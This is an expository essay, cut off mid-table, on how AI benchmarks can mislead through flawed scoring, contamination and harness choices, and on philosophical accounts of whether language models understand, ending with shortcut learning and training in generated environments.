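Construct validity depends on what someone claims a score shows. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used collection of grade-school math problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge it generally valid for measuring how well models do such problems, though they think models had probably seen some of them in training. They are less satisfied with the score as evidence of logical reasoning. The problems also require reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which ability was missing. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already objected more broadly to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress in AI.

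Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. When developers defined the ability they wanted to measure, the definition was contested 47.8% of the time. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. With 500 problems and a score near 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead may be due to chance. The choice of problems can also make scores misleading. AIME, a math contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well on it may still fail with larger ones. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

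### Strict scoring and lenient scoring

Even a well-chosen set of tasks needs correct scoring. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that a system gets right, $r$ the share of right results that the scoring rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong results that it accepts. The reported score is

$$S=a(1-r)+(1-a)f$$

Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right both in a simulator and in real use. The simulator's checks are lenient and accept a fifth of the agent's wrong results, so it scores 76% there. The real-world checks are strict and reject a fifth of its right results, so it scores 56%. An engineer would see a 20-point performance gap, although the agent did equally well in both places.

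Scoring errors matter less when the engineer only wants to compare systems on one test. If $r$ and $f$ are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the better system still scores higher. Contamination, where a model saw the test's questions or answers during training, can make a worse system score higher.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Given a bug report and the project's code, a model writes a fix, and a program then runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%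 of the 138.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one programmer fixed three bugs at once, but the problem describes only one while the tests cover all three.

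About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside information, a flawless engineer would score about 84%. The best model score at the time was 80.9%. A critic who attributed all 19 missing points to the models' limitations would then have been holding them to a standard no engineer could meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

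The same audit found that the benchmark also overstated models' abilities. Its problems come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been introduced around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every problem. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them to the models, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

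Contamination does the most harm where the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also meet the unstated requirements. Suppose model X solves 80% of the problems, but overly strict tests reject a fifth of its correct solutions, so it scores 64%. Model Y solves only 70%, but it has memorized what the tests check for, so they reject none of its correct solutions. Y therefore ranks above X, even though X is better at programming.

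OpenAI's sample made strict tests easier to find than lenient ones. If a problem's tests let a bad fix through, a model would seem to solve it consistently, and the problem would not be among the 138. A second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both faults in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken. A separate review by engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%.

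By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total. Some of those passes may be sound fixes that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test, but others may be incomplete fixes or remembered answers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but its audits also cast doubt on the models' successes. A project's maintainers might reject even a fix that passes a sound test.

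Errors in an answer key would cause a similar problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. If the key to such a test were wrong for a fifth of the problems, a perfect mathematician would score 80%, and a score of 98% would suggest that the model had seen the key.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The foundation behind the benchmark published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI launched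 it in September 2026.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to its task. In this case the harness describes the game to the model, reads the chosen action from the model's reply and carries it out. It also decides how much of the earlier exchange the model receives before its next move. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

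| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each published score is the best in its column, and the two use different effort settings. At the same effort setting, scores differ by 36 to 81 points between the harnesses, far more than they differ between maximum reasoning and no reasoning within either column.

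In the decision theory used for robots, the harness provides part of the memory that serves as the belief $b_t$. Changing the harness therefore changes the policy, so the two columns belong to different policies built around the same model. Neither column measures the model's ability alone, since the model can't play the game without some harness.

The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. When it let GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, keep its reasoning and gave it condensed histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so by Firestone's standard the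 Provider Adapter is probably the fairer comparison with people. Still, a customer who runs Astra in a plainer harness should not expect 99.9%. The games also differ from most real work because their rules are fixed and their goals are definite. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

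### Human-centered bias and hidden competence

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply Chomsky's distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a good score shows competence, but seldom doubt that a bad score shows its absence. The two philosophers call this failure to question bad scores auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks obstacles that are not part of the ability under test.

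One such obstacle is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They tested this both by asking a model to pick sentence 1 or 2 and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, since a model can follow the grammar of a sentence without being good at answering questions about grammar. A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps. One process inside a network can also interfere with another, as when memorized answers get in the way of a general method that the network has also learned.

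Unequal conditions can distort comparisons with people in the same way. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

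Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, that a system lacks real competence if it works differently from a person. They argue that a network can add if it has a general method of addition, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorized sums. By that standard, a skill is hollow if its method fails on new cases, whether or not people use the same method.

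The obvious objection is that hidden competence can excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, and a system's defenders can always say that the actual conditions were not ideal. For example, they could claim that the X-ray network that follows a hospital's tag is excellent at diagnosis, and that testing it at hospitals without tags is unfair.

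Their own account of obstacles rules out this excuse. A failure counts as superficial only if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its success. The tag explains the network's success, so the network loses the skill itself when the tag is missing. If a model fails because it loses its notes between moves, that failure can count as superficial as long as its method for planning each move is intact.

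An excuse should also make a testable prediction. If lost memory is the obstacle, restoring the memory should restore performance, as it largely did for Astra. Firestone describes a failure that no such excuse could explain. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Sharper eyesight could not explain why people did better, and neither could a limited choice of labels, because people had the same two labels. Ducklings manage similar tasks. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability. The result is from 2018 and applies to networks of that design, not to today's language models.

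Testers can't always tell whether a change to a test removed an obstacle or supplied the missing skill. A few examples in a prompt could hardly have taught Lampinen's models English grammar, but a worked solution to a math problem may teach a model the method it was supposed to have already. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the network, which can sometimes show which of the two happened. Hidden competence doesn't help a customer who needs correct results today, but it may help a developer a lot if changing two settings would bring it out.

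### Telling the three explanations apart

An engineer can usually find out which explanation fits a failure by re-judging the outcomes by hand, replaying the same actions in simulation and in the real world, and changing the cues while keeping the task the same. Re-judging should come first, because it may show that a recorded failure was a scoring error.

Suppose a shop's refund agent succeeds with 90 of 100 requests in a mock shop and 60 of 100 in live use. An engineer asks several experienced staff to judge both the successes and the failures, without telling them which ones the automatic check passed. In the mock shop, 10 of the 90 successes were wrong, because the check looked only for a refund and ignored the amount. In live use, 12 of the 40 failures were correct refunds that the check missed because the customer left before confirming. The corrected counts are 80 in the mock shop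 and 72 in live use, so measurement error accounted for 22 points of the 30-point gap.

That leaves 28 real failures in live use. The engineer sends the recorded commands from each one to the mock shop, starting from the same orders and accounts. In 15 cases the commands work there, which suggests that the simulator is at fault. For instance, the mock shop accepts refunds to expired cards, but the real payment service doesn't. The replay is best run on a copy of the records, so that no refund is paid twice. As with robots, the replay tests the simulator only on the recorded actions.

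In the other 13 cases, the commands fail in both shops, so the agent chose the wrong action. The engineer looks for a cue that these requests share and finds that they all contain the word "broken". She replaces it with "damaged", which leaves the correct refund unchanged, and adds "broken" to requests that the agent had handled correctly. If the agent now gets the first group right and the second group wrong, it has learned a shortcut. If the mistakes don't move with the word, she has ruled out only that cue, and the agent may have learned another shortcut or never have learned the task.

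A failure can also have more than one cause. The agent may have learned its shortcut because the simulated customers wrote "broken" only when they wanted a full refund. In that case both the agent's rule and the simulator are at fault, and the engineer would have to change the simulated customers and retrain the agent.

When Luo and colleagues left the key terms of translated requests in English, several models made fewer errors, which suggests that copying the user's words was part of the problem. Sending the rejected calls to real services would show how many of the remaining errors came from exact matching.

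## What understanding requires beyond correct answers

Suppose engineers fix the simulator and the test, train the system not to use shortcuts, and it then gets every answer right. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it understands what it is doing, because they disagree about what understanding is.

Suppose a teacher asks for the rhyme scheme of a four-line poem whose lines end in "stone", "light", "alone" and "night". A student and a language model both answer "ABAB", meaning that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The student may have listened to the words, or she may have guessed, since ABAB is very common and four lines allow only 15 schemes. The model may have compared the sounds in some way, or it may have produced the letters that usually follow such a question.

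### Turing's conversation test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

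Correct answers matter less in Turing's imitation game than one might expect. In his sample exchanges, the witness refuses to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate in 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, but gets a total that is off by 100. Turing later says that a machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose, or its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The game is hard because the interrogator can ask about almost any subject.

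Turing compares the imitation game to an oral exam, which shows whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

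The teacher could question the student and the model like this, perhaps asking each for a fifth line that fits the pattern. If both kept answering sensibly, Turing would see no good reason to credit only the student with understanding. He thought that anyone who also demanded proof of inner feeling would have to doubt other people's minds as well. Failing the game proves less than passing it, since he allowed that a machine might think very differently from us and be recognized as a machine for that reason.

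However, a single verdict on a conversation is a crude measure. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests that show where a system succeeds and fails on different dimensions of understanding.

### Block's machine that looks everything up

Human judges are also easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned her father, it replied with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

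Block therefore removes the judge from Turing's test. In his improved version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that would have this capacity but no intelligence.

People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every such conversation in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The interrogator replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour ends.

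The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, but it does so only by searching a list, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. So being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games look brilliant but are no evidence of his own intelligence.

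A machine doesn't have to work the way people do to be intelligent. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds used quite different methods. He rules out certain methods, such as looking up whole conversations, but says little about what an intelligent system needs instead, suggesting only that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at $10^{15}$, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The list would then contain

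$$\big(10^{15}\big)^{100}=10^{1500}$$

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Some researchers might amend the definition to require that a system avoid such an explosion of possibilities. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the amendment concerns what happens inside the system.

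His answer succeeds as an objection to the definition, but the size of the list still matters when judging a real machine. If 1,000 different words can end a line, four lines can end in a trillion ($1{,}000^4$) combinations. A program that stored an answer for each combination would need a trillion entries, while one that stored the sound of each word would need only 1,000 and a rule for comparing sounds. A model that correctly labels new poems from across that range is therefore very unlikely to be looking up whole answers. Broad success can be good evidence of a better method even if it does not define understanding, but it isn't proof. Block points out that a modest list combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might talk as well as most people, who also get bored and misread things.

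On Block's view, then, the teacher has to find out how the student and the model reached their answers. If the student had memorized a key to the anthology, her "ABAB" would show no more understanding than the machine's pun.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) makes the stronger claim that no program is enough for understanding, however sophisticated its method. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

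Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand back when he receives symbols of certain shapes. The people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, the new element in this argument is that readers put themselves inside the system instead of judging it from outside.

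If the rules also covered poetry, Searle would hand back the Chinese for "ABAB" without knowing that the marks stand for words or that anything rhymes.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders answer that he would contain two subsystems, one understanding English and the other Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

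That objection is fair, but Searle's own argument has a similar gap. His failure to understand the story shows only that he lacks access to whatever the supposed Chinese subsystem knows. He would need a further argument to show that the subsystem knows nothing.

The robot reply is a proposal to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to real things. Searle notes that this gives up the claim that a program is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself in the robot's head, following the same kind of rules as before, without knowing that some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the arms. By the same reasoning, a microphone that let the language model hear "stone" and "alone" would only supply it with more symbols.

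Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French stories less well than English ones and German ones less well still. But he insists that a computer's understanding is zero. He thinks brains are machines that understand, and that something made of different materials could too if it had the same causal powers. Which materials have those powers is an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

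This makes Searle's account hard to apply to the model. No set of answers about rhyme would settle whether the model understands it, and neither would a complete description of the program. Researchers would need to know which properties of the brain produce understanding, and Searle does not identify them. He does admit that people would reasonably attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until they learned that a formal program explained its behavior.

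### Comprehension built from competences

The philosopher Daniel Dennett believed that comprehension is an effect of having many competences, and he thought most people have this backwards. In a talk published by Big Think, he says we send children to university to acquire comprehension because we think competence comes from it. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, finds the same idea in the work of Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces well-designed animals without knowing how to make them, and a computer can do sums without knowing what arithmetic is.

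In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett calls comprehension "partial and variable" even in humans. Children learn to use words before they notice they are doing so, and they gradually adjust their meanings to match those of the people around them. Some animals have a simpler substitute for comprehension. A rat can learn to avoid a smell after one bad experience, but Dennett points out that it relies on the smell so mindlessly that it is easy to trick. A creature with more comprehension tests possible actions in an internal model before it acts.

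On this view, the student can come to understand rhyme schemes gradually, without a single moment when her understanding begins. At first she may say "ABAB" because the teacher praised that answer last time. Later she hears rhymes in unfamiliar poems, writes some of her own, notices when a line breaks the pattern, and explains the problem to a friend. Each new ability adds to her understanding, and we could credit the model with understanding in the same gradual way.

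Dennett recommended that researchers who study animals assume an animal lacks human-level comprehension unless the evidence requires otherwise. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of his 2017 book, reports that he expected computers to become more competent but doubted that they would soon comprehend, because they lacked autonomy and the social practices of human life.

Searle and Dennett both accept that understanding comes in degrees, but they disagree about whether a computer program can have any. Dennett thinks comprehension can arise from parts that have none, as it did in evolution. Searle could reply that a man in a room can follow any number of additional rules without learning what a single Chinese word means.

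### Knowing what would happen if something changed

Other philosophers start from what understanding lets a person work out. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find considerable agreement that understanding involves seeing how things are connected. Stephen Grimm describes it as the ability to see how the parts of something fit together, and links it to identifying causes. Henk de Regt and Alison Hills hold that it lets a person deal with new situations and predict what would happen if things were different. James Woodward's work on causal explanation supplies a related test. If one thing causes another, intervening to change the first should, under suitable conditions, change the second, and a good explanation indicates how.

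The teacher can therefore change the poem and ask for the new rhyme scheme. The last column of this table shows the answers someone would give if they ignored sound and compared only the last three letters of each line.

| Change to the poem | New line endings | Correct scheme | Scheme by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stone, light, alone, night | ABAB | ABAB |
| Swap lines 2 and 3 | stone, alone, light, night | AABB | AABB |
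| Swap lines 1 and 3 | alone, light, stone, night | ABAB | ABAB |
| "Night" becomes "white" | stone, light, alone, white | ABAB | ABAC |
| "Alone" becomes "gone" | stone, light, gone, night | ABCB | ABAB |

Someone who had only memorized "ABAB" would fail at the first swap. The person who goes by spelling knows that the scheme depends on the order of the lines, but is wrong about what makes two lines rhyme. On this account too, understanding comes in degrees, depending on how many of the relevant connections someone grasps. A good test also includes changes that should not affect the answer, such as the second swap. Otherwise, a system could score well by giving a new answer whenever the poem changes.

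This test is much sharper than asking for the scheme once, but it still consists of questions and answers. Block's imaginary list of every sensible hour-long conversation would include it. A defender of the dependence account must either accept that Block's machine understands rhyme or say that a real grasp of the connections requires more than correct answers. The second option makes the account partly a view about inner processes, like Block's. The test can also miss understanding that a person can't put into words. A poet who writes flawless ABAB stanzas by ear may never have learned to label them with letters.

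### Grades of understanding in language models

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed what they called a heated debate over whether large language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes skeptics ranging from Bender and Koller, who reject the idea that these models understand anything, to Marcus and Davis, who collect the models' mistakes as evidence against it. Mitchell and Krakauer did not define understanding themselves, but they concluded that researchers need to distinguish different modes of it, and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's.

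Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems understand, even though these systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* cites Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who argues that predicting the next word well requires understanding the world and that models have come to do so. Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone will never approach human intelligence. The essay sides more with LeCun, because people have bodies, intervene in the world and care about the results of their actions.

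Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. They tie each grade to a kind of mechanism that researchers can look for inside a network. For example, researchers have found a component in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Conceptual understanding, the lowest grade, requires an internal feature that unifies the many forms one thing can take. A feature for rhyme would respond to "stone" and "alone" and also to "light" and "white", whose endings are spelled differently, but not to every pair of similar words. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into particular facts and updates them when something changes, such as when the teacher changes the last word of the third line to "gone". Principled understanding requires a compact rule in place of many memorized facts. For rhyme,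 this could mean comparing the sounds of line endings rather than recalling the schemes of known poems.

A model can have a mechanism of this kind and still use cruder ones alongside it. It may recall a critic's description of a famous sonnet but compare the sounds in a new poem. Beckmann and Queloz would therefore ask which mechanism produced a particular answer, and they think it is a mistake to ask how much language models understand in general.

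A skeptic can object that any network that predicts text well will contain internal features that correlate with what the text describes, just as a thermometer tracks the weather without having a concept of it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation is not enough. Drawing on other philosophers, they also require that a feature help cause the model's behavior and that the model's use of the feature explain its success. They then consider whether a model can misapply a concept, as people can. On one account they cite, training selects internal states for their effects, which gives those states a function, so a state can be in error when it responds to the wrong thing.

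These conditions would not satisfy Searle. A person with enough time and paper could do all the network's calculations by hand, including those of the rhyme feature, without knowing they had anything to do with poetry. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. They also assume that understanding means grasping connections. Someone who thinks it requires a body or a life among other people can accept every finding about the network's internal workings and still deny that the model understands.

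### Reliability is a separate question

Unlike the teacher, a publisher who needs rhyme schemes for 10,000 poems wants to know how often a system will be right on poems like hers, and she can find out by checking a sample. Suppose a simple program with a pronouncing dictionary gets 99% right and a tired student gets 95%. The publisher should use the program, even though Searle would say it understands nothing and Block might well say that matching dictionary entries is too simple a process to count as intelligent.

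The student can also fail because she lacks some fact, even though she understands the idea. Shakespeare's Sonnet 116 ends by rhyming "proved" with "loved", which don't rhyme in most modern accents, so a student who judges by ear will say that the last two lines don't rhyme. Someone who has only memorized that Shakespeare's sonnets follow the scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG will answer correctly without reading the poem. But the memorized scheme fails for Sonnet 126, which has only twelve lines and rhymes in pairs, and the student will do better there by listening for the rhymes. She could also miscount the lines in either poem because she is tired, which Chomsky would call a failure of performance rather than competence.

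A network's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. The Yale Review's essay describes a network that judged skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call one malignant if the photo contained a ruler, a shortcut like the hospital's tag. The network could remain accurate for years at clinics that take photos the same way. A better grasp of what makes a lesion malignant would help mainly where the photos differ and nobody has yet been able to test the network.

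Understanding can thus be a reason to expect reliability in new conditions, at least on accounts that tie it to grasping connections, but it doesn't guarantee reliability. Sutskever argues that models have come to understand the world, but he also says that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". These claims are compatible because what a model has learned is a separate question from how far its skills carry over to new conditions.

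Calling a skill hollow means judging it unreliable. For example, a model may identify an ABAB rhyme scheme but fail to write four lines that follow it. Some researchers call this pattern Potemkin understanding. The failure is reason enough not to rely on the model for writing verse, but it alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the concept of a rhyme scheme or has it and fails at some other step, such as choosing words that rhyme.

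## Whether more varied training removes the failures

A system that relies on a shortcut fails when the shortcut stops working. One remedy is to make the shortcut fail during training, as OpenAI did by training its robot hand in a wider range of simulated worlds. Optimists expect this to work for most hollow skills, because with enough variety only the intended rule keeps earning rewards. Skeptics expect the failures to reappear in conditions just outside the wider range.

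Some simple arithmetic shows where they disagree. Suppose a task has $K$ possible shortcuts, and each works in any given training environment with probability $s$. If the environments are independent, the average number of shortcuts that work in all $n$ of them is

$$K s^{n}$$

If each of 1,000 shortcuts has an independent probability $s=0.9$ of working in any one environment, on average about 349 will work in all of ten environments, and only 0.03 in all of a hundred. But the same program often generates all the environments, and they may share some regularity that nobody thought to vary. A shortcut based on that regularity has $s=1$, so generating more environments with the same program won't remove it.

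### Generated game levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. A program generates its levels, so the researchers could train agents on as many as they liked and test them on new ones. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with a simple network and by agents with a deeper one.

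| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement on new levels came from variety rather than extra practice. An agent with 100 levels could largely memorize them. Some tasks needed far more variety. In a maze game where agents saw only their immediate surroundings and had to remember the rest, a gap between performance on training mazes and new ones remained at 16,000 mazes and closed at about 128,000.

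Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks generalized better. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

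These results favor the optimists, but the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. CoinRun's generator always put the coin at the far right, so running to the end worked in every level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on this problem, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin could appear elsewhere, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It probably picked up most of those coins because they were in its way.

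*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. Even that narrow variation taught the agent to get the coin rather than go to the end, which training on 100,000 levels that varied everything except the coin's position had not done.

However, a few levels with a moved coin may not be enough. If one training level in 50 has a moved coin, and half of the moved coins still lie on the agent's path, an agent that ignores coins loses only 1% of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to replace the shortcut.

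The networks in these experiments were small and learned each game from scratch. A language model starts with skills and facts learned from a huge amount of text, so it may need fewer environments to learn a task, but it has more memorized material to use as a shortcut.

### Practising in a fictional world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained language models to search for information about fictional people. A program creates 1,000 people in 100 family trees, adds friendships between them, and writes a short article about each person from a template. It also composes questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" and works out the answers from its own records. Each link in the chain is a "hop", and a question can have up to seven. The model receives only the question, so it has to search the articles, read what it finds and search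 again.

The researchers used about 55,000 questions, each once, and had the model make eight attempts at every question. A program gave attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and compared it with the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, so an environment needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

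The reward is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how much of the answer is correct) with recall $R$ (how much of the correct answer it includes) as $2PR/(P+R)$. The real-text benchmarks use the same measure on individual words. If the expected answer is "Julian Lennon", the answer "Lennon" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

The four models had at most about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows their F1 scores, in percent, before and after training in the fictional world. HotpotQA contains two-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, and FRAMES contains questions with up to 15 hops. SynthWorlds-RM contains questions about real people and things, while SynthWorlds-SM contains questions with the same structure about invented ones.

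| Model | HotpotQA | SynthWorlds-RM | SynthWorlds-SM | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 12.6 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 16.2 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 6.8 → 23.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

Every model improved on every benchmark, although the fictional articles took their wording from a template and shared no facts with the real ones. The models also did as well in a new fictional world of the same size as in the one they had trained in, and only slightly worse in one ten times larger. They must have learned something more general than the facts of their training world, though part of it may have been as basic as how to use a search tool.

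### Fictional facts compared with Wikipedia

To see what difference the fiction made, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles. The next table gives results for the two Qwen models from one training run on each kind of data. Its first column averages scores on HotpotQA and two other benchmarks that draw on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions.

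| Model and training | Three 2018 benchmarks | SynthWorlds-RM | SynthWorlds-SM | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
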